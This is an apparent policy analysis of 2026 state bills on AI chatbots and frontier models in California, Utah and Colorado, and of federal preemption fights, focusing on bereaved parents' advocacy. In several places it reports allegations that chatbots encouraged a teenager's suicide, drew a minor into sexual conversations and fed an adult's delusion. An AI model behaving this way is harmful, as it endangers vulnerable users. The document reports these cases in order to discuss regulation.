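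The legislature took up the subject again in the spring. Padilla's SB 1119 was part of a package that would create a public system for reporting incidents, have the attorney general develop auditing standards and let families sue, according to Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026). The package revived parts of the original AB 1064. At a Senate committee hearing on 20 April, Adam's mother, Maria Raine, described his conversations with ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media supported SB 1119, Citizen Portal reported. The committee approved the bill 7 to 0, and the Judiciary Committee then passed it.

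Opponents including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet made the new argument that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, which was barely four months old. They also said that terms such as "psychological harm" were vague. As Leicht had warned, the narrow law became a reason to oppose a stronger one, although the committees still approved the bill. Padilla, by contrast, had called SB 243 the "bedrock" for further regulation.

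A second bill, SB 300, would close one of the gaps in SB 243, which requires operators only to take reasonable measures against sexual content. SB 300 would require them to prevent minors from seeing any, and would tie their age checks to the state's age verification laws. Senator Padilla's office reported that the bill had passed the Senate.

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and families can sue under it. The Raine family was still pressing for chatbot protections in California in late August 2026, during the last week of the legislative session. It is unclear whether SB 1119 or SB 300 became law.

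## Utah in 2026: bereaved parents back a frontier AI bill

California dealt with chatbots and frontier models in separate bills. In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work for Google, introduced a bill that covered both. HB 286 would have required the largest AI companies to publish one plan for protecting children and another for preventing catastrophes.

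Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had campaigned for California's SB 53, supported the bill from the start. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, says AI experts and child safety groups contributed to the bill. Adam Billen of Encode had not mentioned the chatbot deaths when he testified for SB 53, but in Utah he said families were "already suffering immense AI driven tragedies".

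### What HB 286 required

In the text the House committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used almost the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and, like SB 53, placed most duties only on large developers. Each large developer would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan, and those running a popular chatbot would also have needed a child protection plan.

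| | Child protection plan | Public safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed one | Large developers running a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users | All large developers |
| The danger | A chatbot treating a minor in a way that, from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress | A catastrophe, defined almost exactly as in SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage) |
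| Contents of both plans | Assessing and reducing the risk, using outside assessors, responding to incidents, making sure staff follow the plan | The same |
| Contents of one plan only | None | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model against theft, risks from models used inside the company |

The child protection plan was the main difference between HB 286 and SB 53, whose definition of catastrophe did not cover the death of one child. HB 286 covered harm to one child separately, so it did not need to broaden that definition. The two plans were also very similar, as supporters of carry-over would expect.

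HB 286 also adopted SB 53's published risk summaries and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and extended both to chatbots that harm a single child. The incident reports would have gone to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which could also have let members of the public, including parents, report incidents. The 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers still applied only to catastrophic risks, so it did not cover a chatbot encouraging one teenager's suicide.

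The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state or inside the company. The protection would have covered reports of a threat to the public or to a single minor's safety. Employees who faced retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

The bill would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, though some press accounts reported these as fixed sums. The attorney general would have had to sue to collect the penalties, but would not have had to show that the violation hurt anyone.

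Under HB 286, companies would have written their own safety plans. The bill would not have limited what a chatbot could tell a child, required age checks or given injured families a new right to sue. Fiefia told the committee that he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety standards, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*. The three California bills of 2025 had also lost their audit requirements.

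### From a unanimous committee vote to the White House memo

The House committee heard the bill on 27 January. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had cited extinction and biological weapons when he supported SB 1047 in 2024, now spoke about children. He asked who suffered the worst of AI's harm and answered, "our kids. I'm a dad, that's why I'm here today" (Davis Journal's *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (2026)). Parents who spoke during public comment were worried about social media and similar technologies. The committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

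When HB 286 reached the House floor, Fiefia told his colleagues about a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. He said the company behind the chatbot had rushed it out to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. The Raine family makes the same allegations about OpenAI. "This was preventable," Fiefia said. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold.

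UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House put off its vote a few days after the White House sent its memo opposing the bill. But the legislative record, as given in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286*, shows that the House circled (postponed) the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo. Deseret News' *Utah legislature responds to Trump administration letter* (2026) reports that House leaders cancelled the vote because of unresolved questions.

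The memo therefore cannot have caused the first delay, although the White House may have contributed to it. Axios, which broke the story of the memo in mid-February, reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to proceed. Its source said the administration offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

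In its one-sentence memo of 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no reasons.

Half of HB 286 was about protecting children, and Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had exempted child safety protections. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) concluded that the White House appeared to have broken a promise. But the administration could have opposed the other half, on frontier AI, without contradicting the order. If that half was the objection, officials could have asked Fiefia to delete it, but according to Axios they did not.

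Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said at a meeting in Washington on 19 February that states should lead on AI policy, as reported in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

### The letter from Jennie DeSerio and other parents

In the last week of February, a group of parents asked Cox and three legislative leaders to revive the bill. Jennie DeSerio, who was born and raised in Ogden, Utah, led them. Her son Mason Edens died by suicide in November 2022 at age 16.

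DeSerio blames TikTok, not a chatbot, for the death of her son Mason, and she is suing over it. She says that after a breakup, the app's recommendation algorithm moved him within 13 days from encouraging videos about depression to a stream of videos about suicide. She describes the algorithm as AI, but HB 286 would not have applied to a video feed.

Deseret News reported that eight other parents signed her letter, while Mitchell (2026), in *‘Social Media Murdered My Son’*, counted ten parents in all. The harms to their children included fentanyl sales, cyberbullying, sexual extortion, and self-harm that the parents blamed on social media algorithms and chatbots. Parents RISE!, the group behind the letter, had also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

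The parents called HB 286 "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country". They said social media companies "never had to disclose what they knew about the risks" to children, and they saw "the same deadly cycle" beginning with AI. DeSerio told Mitchell that companies should report it when they missed something that harmed children, and should publish every safety test result before releasing a product. HB 286 would have required only summaries.

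The parents had concluded from their experience that companies hide what they know. That belief is a better basis than sympathy alone for concern to carry over to catastrophic risk, because it gives them a reason to want disclosure about biological weapons as well as chatbots. However, the passages of the letter that the press quoted are about children, families and the AI industry's influence, and do not mention weapons or loss of control. The parents knowingly backed a bill that covered catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether they would have campaigned as hard for that half alone.

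They were also angry at the White House and asked Utah's leaders to "stand up to David Sacks", Trump's adviser on AI. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) quotes their complaint that officials "unwilling to sit with the families paying the price" had not earned the authority to kill the bill. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump wanted a national framework that protected children, and that talks with state leaders were continuing.

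Jacob Irwin, who says a chatbot harmed him, supported the bill. He worked in cybersecurity and is one of seven people who sued OpenAI in November 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that he had worked out how to travel faster than light. Doctors diagnosed AI-induced mania, and he spent 60 days recovering in hospital. He called Fiefia's proposals "a great step in the right direction" and is now studying for a degree in AI safety. The bill would have done little for someone in his position, because he was an adult and his illness, though serious, did not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

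### Why the legislature's leaders let it die

Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, had told reporters in February that he understood the White House's concerns about states using their laws to direct the federal government on national security. HB 286 did not appear to do that. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact their published plans to protect national security.

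On 2 March, Schultz told Deseret News that the bill would probably not get a floor vote. He said it "went well beyond protecting kids" and included "troubling" regulation that lawmakers needed more time to work through. He was objecting to the bill's frontier half. The parents' stories did not persuade him to accept that half, and the child protection plans failed along with it.

Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore, who had written most of Utah's earlier AI laws, objected that HB 286 shaped a widely applicable technology rather than responding to a particular use of it. He thought rules on consumer products would protect children better. He had already said in January, before the memo, that Utah wanted a "super light touch on the technology and the development of AI" (KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026)).

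Fiefia replied that the bill did not affect development or micromanage algorithms, and only asked companies to say how they would keep people safe. He was right that it set no technical standards, but it would have required companies to explain how they protected a model from theft and what risks they ran by using it internally, before any consumer had seen it. Cullimore's objection is therefore somewhat persuasive against the public safety plan, but much less so against the child protection plan, which applied only to chatbots the public already used.

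His principle of regulating only uses would rule out most frontier measures, because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before selling a product. Legislators who follow this principle can pass many laws for bereaved parents without addressing those dangers.

Other leaders worried that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country in an AI race. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, was ready to "walk away" if necessary. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, said HB 286 added requirements on top of New York's and California's that would be very hard to comply with.

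The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 3 March, according to Better Utah, an advocacy group that tracks legislation. The bill never reached the Senate, and when the session closed on 6 March, the clerk filed it with the bills that had not passed. Fiefia said he had meant to start a conversation and would keep working on the approach with industry and others (KSL, *Utah built a shield against AI harm*).

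### HB 438, the chatbot bill that also failed

Schultz said that the House would instead move forward "for sure" with HB 438, Fiefia's other bill, which dealt with companion chatbots and drew on recommendations from the state's AI policy office. The bill would have barred the chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and required them to refer users in crisis to help and regularly remind minors that they were not human. It covered the companies that operated these chatbots and had no provisions on catastrophic risk.

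The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, while HB 286 was still on hold. The leadership appeared to be offering a narrow fix in place of a frontier measure. The Senate rejected HB 438 on 5 March by 12 votes to 15, with two senators absent, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* and Better Utah. The bill fell three votes short of the 15 needed to pass the 29-member Senate.

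Legislators had already softened the bill. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required safety protocols, independent evaluation of those protocols, and public reports. Cullimore proposed the last Senate version on the evening of the vote. Its opening summary lists annual reports to the state but no independent evaluation. Reminders for minors had gone from every hour in the version the House passed to every three hours.

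It is unclear why the Senate rejected HB 438. Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate, Schultz supported it, and it regulated use in the way Cullimore preferred. The White House memo did not mention it. Its defeat makes it harder to blame HB 286's frontier provisions alone for the loss of that bill's child protection plans, since HB 438 had no frontier provisions and the Senate still rejected it. It also meant that the failure of HB 286 did not lead to a chatbot law protecting children.

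### What Utah voters said

A January poll found that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to have safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", and 76% strongly supported it. Public Opinion Strategies conducted the poll for Encode and the Secure AI Project, whose donor links and lobbying drew criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The question combined the two halves of HB 286, so the result doesn't show whether voters cared about critical risks, children, or both.

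The Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, asked 1,147 voters who should be responsible for children's safety. The survey ran from 27 January to 9 February and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Deseret News reported that 80% thought monitoring a child's AI use was mainly the parents' job, while 8% chose technology companies and 3% chose the state government.

These results are compatible. HB 286 would have made companies explain how they dealt with risks that parents cannot see, and it did not propose that the state monitor children's use of AI. Voters in the Sutherland survey also gave companies the main responsibility for protecting children's data, and between 73% and 87% wanted some regulation of AI in every area of life the survey covered except the family. Monson (2026) reads the findings in *Utah & AI* as support for trusting parents and giving companies general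 guidelines, and a duty to publish one's own safety plan is arguably such a guideline.

DeSerio responded to the emphasis on parents by saying that "there is not a parent in America that can outsmart an algorithm". She had used every parental control she could find. In the survey, parents held technology companies more responsible for keeping harmful content from children than the average voter did.

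The Institute for Family Studies' December 2025 poll of more than 500 Utah voters is better evidence on the two kinds of harm because it asked about them in separate scenarios. More than 70% favoured major fines for companies whose AI persuaded a teenager to die by suicide, gave terrorists bomb-making instructions or interfered with the power grid. Support for punishing a catastrophic harm was therefore high on its own, though people may condemn damage that has already happened more readily than a risk. None of the three polls can show that concern about one harm produced concern about the other.

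Defying the White House did not stop Fiefia from winning a state Senate seat. In a Republican primary on 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and by late November he was senator-elect (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). His win does not show that voters chose him because of AI, but he will sit in the chamber that rejected HB 438.

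By then Cox had moved towards the part of HB 286 that the leaders disliked. In September he asked Congress for guardrails on the development of advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that he was calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in Fiefia's bill.

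## Colorado in 2026: bereaved parents oppose a chatbot safety bill

A bereaved mother in Colorado asked legislators to reject a bill that dealt directly with her case. A month earlier, bereaved parents had asked Utah's leaders to pass a bill that went well beyond their own cases.

Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after opening a Character.AI account. Montoya says one chatbot drew Juliana into sexual conversations she had not invited. She also says Juliana expressed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot more than 50 times and it never urged her to talk to a trusted adult. The family sued, and Character.AI settled with them and several other families in January 2026, so no court ruled on the allegations.

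Montoya contacted lawmakers because she hoped to help design a law that would make chatbots safer for minors. They produced HB 26-1263, which she opposed at its first committee hearing. "No bill is better than this bill," she said, according to *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn't do enough to protect kids* in Kiowa County Press.

### How HB 1263 works

Sean Camacho, a Democratic state representative from Denver, introduced the bill in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties. He told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he was responding to an outcry from constituents, some of whom said chatbots had sexually groomed their children. Only the state's constitutional limits on taxes had come up more often in his conversations with voters that year.

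The law covers AI systems that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation, so it reaches further than California's SB 243, which deals only with companion chatbots. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026):

1. The company estimates each user's age by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods.
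2. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, offer privacy and account controls, and not use points or rewards to keep the child engaged.
3. It must also take "technically feasible" measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual content for that user or simulating emotional dependence.
4. For users of any age, it must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. It reports on the protocol to the state attorney general every year.

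The bill changed a good deal on the way, and not always in the same direction.

| | As introduced in February | As the House amended it in April | After the Senate's changes in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots inside another app or website | Exempt | No general exemption | Exempt, unless the feature is built for companionship or belongs to a social media platform |
| Preventing sexual content for minors | "Reasonable measures" | "Technically feasible measures" | "Technically feasible measures" |
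| Estimating users' ages | No duty | Required | Required |
| Penalty per violation | $1,000 | $5,000, counting each unlawful output separately | $1,000, with no cap on the total |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Critics objected first to an exemption in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) that would have let a company avoid every duty by offering its chatbot as a feature of a larger product. The House deleted the exemption, and a Senate committee then restored a narrower one. Under the committee's wording, Meta's chatbot inside Instagram would have to comply, while an assistant inside a search engine or an office program might not. Two lawyers, Fox and Shah (2026), titled their analysis *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*.

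The parents came to care most about the phrase "technically feasible". Kiowa County Press' *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* reports that House Republicans had complained that "reasonable measures" would let one company do a lot and another do the bare minimum while both claimed to comply. In response, Camacho changed "reasonable" to "technically feasible" in the rule on sexual content. Lori Schott, whose daughter Annalee died by suicide in 2020 after what Schott describes as an addiction to social media, said the new phrase gave the industry "a get-out-of-jail card", because companies would decide for themselves what was feasible.

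Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the campaign for the bill, reads the phrase in the opposite way. Its *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor's Desk* (2026) argues that the only consideration is whether a system can do something, regardless of cost. On that reading, the new test is stricter than the old one because a company could not use expense as a defense. It is certainly feasible to switch off romantic role play for every user under 18.

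But somebody has to decide what a chatbot is capable of, and the companies know the most about that. *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an article in the Slow Tech Revolution newsletter by a writer who testified beside Montoya, describes a senator asking a technology lobbyist who would set the standard. The lobbyist replied that it would be an industry standard, which the companies had not yet created. The House had also voted down a Republican amendment that would have required the attorney general to define the phrase.

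The attorney general, Phil Weiser, decided to write rules although the law doesn't require him to. His office filed a draft on 11 August and took comments until late October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A strict definition in the final rules would answer much of the parents' objection.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A family whose child is harmed by a chatbot cannot sue over a violation, though it could under SB 243, and the penalties go to the state. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a nonpartisan estimate of the law's cost, includes no added staff or money for the attorney general's office. Healthier Colorado calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country. It requires more than SB 243 does regarding users' ages and covers more chatbots, but it is weaker on the right to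 sue.

### Google and the six similar bills

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had contributed heavily to drafting many of the chatbot bills that states considered in 2026, and that some of the resulting laws exempted most of the popular chatbots. Many of the bills followed SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to the industry. According to Wilson's *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (2026), NPR also found that Google had helped shape Colorado's bill.

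Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had compared the bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that March. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but gave companies more protection. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills restricted victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. A company's duties towards children also depended on what it knew about a user's age. Arizona's bill protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account would have had no extra protection.

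Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role and had not responded to The Colorado Sun's request for comment on HB 1263. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that Hawaii's rules on age could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about them. Its vice president, Koustubh Bagchi, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". A company that makes the same requests in every state could produce similar wording without writing a model bill.

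The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Google lobbyists had written the Colorado bill. There is better evidence that they influenced it than that they wrote it. Camacho had said openly that the sponsors worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement. Healthier Colorado says mental health providers and teenage advocates also took part, and legislators later narrowed the exemption that would have helped Google most.

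Some critics of the bill's drafting still preferred it to no bill. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that attorneys general might lack the staff to enforce such laws, and he called the rules on age a "technical loophole". About a week later, he testified in favour of HB 1263 at the hearing where the committee began amending it.

### From the first hearing to the governor's signature

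The House committee heard the bill on 26 March. Mandi Furniss, who later signed the Raines' and Garcia's letter to Congress, joined Montoya in opposing it, as did the National Parents Union and Blue Rising, a Colorado group that campaigns with parents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists the Colorado PTA (the state's parent-teacher association) and a coalition against sexual assault among the supporters. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 3, and the full House passed it by 40 to 24 on 21 April.

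Montoya testified again on 5 May, this time with Schott. A Senate committee then approved the bill 5 to 0. Slow Tech Revolution describes one committee member choking up as she told the two witnesses that this was the best legislators could do. During the floor debate, Senator Mullica, who represents Montoya's district, spoke about the death of Montoya's daughter, Juliana, as he sought to improve the bill. Senators adopted an amendment, but Montoya still opposed the bill, the Miami Herald reported.

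The Senate passed HB 1263 24 to 11 on 11 May. The next day the House accepted the Senate's changes 48 to 16, then passed the amended bill 42 to 22. Both parties split over the bill. Montoya asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto, calling the bill "protection for platforms", according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 29 May. He had vetoed a stricter social media bill the year before, citing privacy and innovation, so he probably did not think HB 1263 would burden companies much.

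The sponsors mainly argued that the bill was urgent. Representative Javier Mabrey said that each day of delay was another day of young people talking to chatbots designed to make them emotionally dependent (The Denver Gazette's *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances*). Healthier Colorado cited a national study of young people who had asked generative AI for mental health advice, which found that more than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. The new law requires companies to make such referrals. Senator John Carson, a Republican sponsor, said that a chatbot's response to somebody in crisis can make the difference between "tragedy and recovery". One teacher who supported the bill compared it to how schools act at once on serious problems and adjust later.

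Passing the bill in 2026 gained less time than this suggests, because its duties start in January 2027, the month in which the legislature next meets. If legislators had dropped HB 1263 and passed a stricter bill in 2027 with a similar delay, children would have gone without its protections for about a year. A crisis referral might save a life in that year, so waiting would be justified only if the weak law made a stronger one much less likely.

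### Whether a weak law blocks a strong one

The parents and their allies believe that passing a weak bill delays stronger legislation. The newsletter Slow Tech Revolution argues that legislators who pass a weak bill and promise to strengthen it return the next session saying "we just passed a bill so we can't pass another one", and repeat this for several years. It adds that weak rules give parents a false sense of security. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was campaigning for an alternative bill in Hawaii, also expected legislators to feel that "they fixed the problem". Their argument is very close to Leicht's about salience, but it comes from people whose only aim is to protect children from chatbots and social media.

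The newsletter relies on its writer's meetings with dozens of lawmakers and does not name a state where this happened. The closest thing to a test is California, where business groups cited SB 243 to argue against the stronger chatbot rules proposed in 2026, but legislators still advanced the new bills.

Colorado's record on AI is mixed. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement for the state's broad 2024 law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, as CBS News reports in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 law since it passed, and they replaced it before it took effect. They were clearly willing to reopen an AI law within two years, but they can also use such revisions to relax the rules.

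The sponsors of HB 1263 said during the session that they would be willing to work on its wording again. Senator Iman Jodeh, another sponsor, said she looked forward to further legislation as the technology changed. Healthier Colorado told Wilson that it had wanted more than the governor signed and planned to build on the law. On 13 October 2026, Montoya, Schott and other parents asked for stronger protections in 2027. Weiser, by then the Democratic candidate for governor and well ahead in the polls, stood beside them.

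None of these is a finished case of a state tightening its chatbot law. SB 243 is little more than a year old, and Colorado's duties have not begun. The claim that a weak law makes the next bill easier to attack is well supported by events in California. The claim that it closes the subject for years looks too strong on the evidence so far. The parents' persistence also matters, because a weak law is more likely to end the discussion if victims accept it and stop campaigning, which Montoya did not do.

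The newsletter also warns that laws like this one will get families' lawsuits thrown out. The text the House approved contained no clause ending claims under other laws, and the official summary of the enacted version mentions none. A company could still tell a jury that it had followed the state's safety rules, which might make a case like the Montoyas' harder to win.

### What the parents wanted instead

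Redirection, as Leicht describes it, works only if the public accepts a narrow fix and stops paying attention. In Colorado, the people with the best claim to speak for the victims opposed the fix, partly because they expected it to use up the political will. Victims do sometimes accept such fixes, as Megan Garcia did when she welcomed SB 243, which has some of the same weaknesses as the Colorado bill.

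Parents who oppose a weak chatbot law do not necessarily support frontier AI measures. Slow Tech Revolution cites the GUARD Act as a model, and that bill covers only chatbots. The parents objected to HB 1263's exemptions, its vague standards and the industry's influence on its wording. Resolving all of these objections would have produced a stronger law, but one still limited to chatbots.

Two groups that opposed the Colorado bill supported frontier rules that legislators had already written in other states. Parents RISE!, for which Schott testified, was behind the letter supporting Utah's HB 286, and Mothers Against Media Addiction had backed SB 53 in California. Nobody in the argument over HB 1263 appears to have proposed frontier rules for Colorado, so the bill does not seem to have displaced any.

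The Tech Oversight Project came closest to widening the argument beyond child safety. In the same newsletter that reported Montoya's request for a veto, it discussed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman in a university shooting, and called for "oversight across the board – even beyond protections for kids". For 2027, the parents wanted only stricter wording in the chatbot law and the return of the bill that Polis had vetoed, which would make social media companies remove accounts that sexually exploit minors or sell guns or drugs.

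## The offer to trade children's safety laws for a block on state AI laws

The Colorado parents could ask for a stronger law in 2027 only because their state still had the power to pass one. Federal preemption could take that power away. When Congress preempts state laws, state officials can no longer enforce them, and families may lose the right to sue under them.

How much authority a state loses depends on the federal text. Congress can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which rules out anything stricter. It can also bar states from regulating a subject while setting no federal rules, which the industry's allies in Congress tried first.

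Most binding American rules on chatbots and frontier models are state laws. A federal ban on state AI regulation would therefore remove the chatbot laws in California (SB 243) and Colorado as well as the frontier laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act). Losing the frontier laws would matter more, because bereaved families could still sue for negligence, as Megan Garcia did, while lawsuits do little to prevent a catastrophe.

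Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about consistency. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that almost everyone would prefer federal AI regulation to state regulation. People disagree about what, if anything, Congress should put in place of the state laws.

### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget package. The House text had no exception for child safety.

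Garcia wrote to Ashley Moody, a Republican senator from Florida, where Garcia lives. She said she knew "firsthand the dangers that American families will face" if AI companies continued to operate without guardrails, Dupré reported in *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*. When her son used Character.AI, no state or federal safety standard written for AI applied to it, and the moratorium would have stopped states from creating one. Garcia argued that the bills before state legislatures were compatible with innovation. Child safety groups, the Teamsters union and the artists of the Human Artistry Campaign also opposed the moratorium.

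In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter and narrower moratorium with Ted Cruz that used federal broadband money as leverage. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that the commerce secretary could withhold funds from states that refused it. She also said the compromise would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*).

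Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after making it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Not all 99 senators objected to the idea in principle, since Blackburn herself had accepted a version of it the day before. Given her long record on children's online safety, families' cases plausibly influenced her. But governors, state legislators and defenders of states' rights also wanted the moratorium gone, and the vote doesn't show how much influence they had compared with the parents.

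### The coalition of November 2025

That November, House Republican leaders considered putting a block on state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. They were already thinking of combining the block with rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025).

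The campaign group Demand Progress organised a letter against the plan. More than 250 organisations signed it, including SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Mozilla and Friends of the Earth. In Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*, the group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with children and, she said, contributed to teenagers' suicides, in support of the letter.

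In the letter, the signatories listed lost protections for children's privacy and civil rights, as well as "large-scale threats like aiding in cyber attacks on critical infrastructure" and the production of biological weapons. SAG-AFTRA had cited the same two dangers when it supported SB 1047 a year earlier. The Children's Advocacy Institute had backed SB 53.

This is good evidence of carry-over in what organisations ask for, but weaker evidence of what they care about most. Each signatory had its own state laws to protect, and a coalition gives up nothing by listing many harms. Still, a moratorium on every state AI law gave both children's advocates and people worried about weapons a reason to oppose it. In December, congressional leaders left preemption, which Trump had endorsed, out of the defence bill. It was the second defeat for the idea in five months.

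### What the executive order's carve-out protects

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one works through other means:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Officials draw up a list of state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy.
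- Agencies may withhold federal broadband funds from states that regulate AI in ways the administration opposes.
- Two senior officials write a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws.

As written, the order's exception for "child safety protections" applies only to the proposal for Congress, so the attorney general could sue over a state chatbot law without violating that exception.

In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, written for a Stanford law and technology centre, Pfefferkorn expected officials to respect the carve-out everywhere anyway. She argued that suing states over laws against AI-made child abuse images would look terrible, and that the task force would have too few staff to challenge everything. Sparing child safety laws would let it concentrate on the few states with "big-picture AI governance laws", such as California and Colorado.

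If she is right, the carve-out makes frontier laws more exposed, because it exempts the laws with the most sympathetic beneficiaries and leaves those whose beneficiaries nobody can name. It also gives children's groups, which helped defeat the moratorium when it threatened everyone, less reason to object. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* describes the carve-out as recognizing that protecting children was not negotiable for key lawmakers. Protecting the public from a stolen or uncontrolled model did not have the same status.

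The protection for children's safety laws was also unreliable, since it did not stop the White House from opposing all of Utah's HB 286 two months later.

### The White House framework of March 2026

By mid-March 2026 the administration and House Republican leaders hoped to attach a block on state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democratic votes, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). On 20 March the White House published a short framework for federal AI legislation, and its first subject was children.

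The White House wanted Congress to require age checks for AI services that minors are likely to use, parental controls, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also warned against "open-ended liability" that might lead to excessive litigation, although parents had asked the Senate for the right to hold companies liable.

Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, sets out the three kinds of state law that the administration wanted Congress to rule out:

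1. Laws that regulate AI development. SB 53's requirement that companies publish and follow a safety framework is a likely target, though its incident reporting might survive because it also concerns models already in use.
2. Laws that penalise developers for what other people do unlawfully with their models. Campaigners who wanted to hold developers responsible for sexual deepfakes had asked for exactly this kind of law.
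3. Laws that unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI.

The framework would let states enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws protecting children. Kraus points out that lawyers sometimes use this phrase for laws that cover a subject without singling it out. On that interpretation, a general ban on child sexual abuse material would survive because it applies whether or not the image was made with AI, but a law written specifically for chatbots, such as SB 243, might be blocked. The White House would then have withdrawn much of the protection that Trump's order gave children's safety laws in December.

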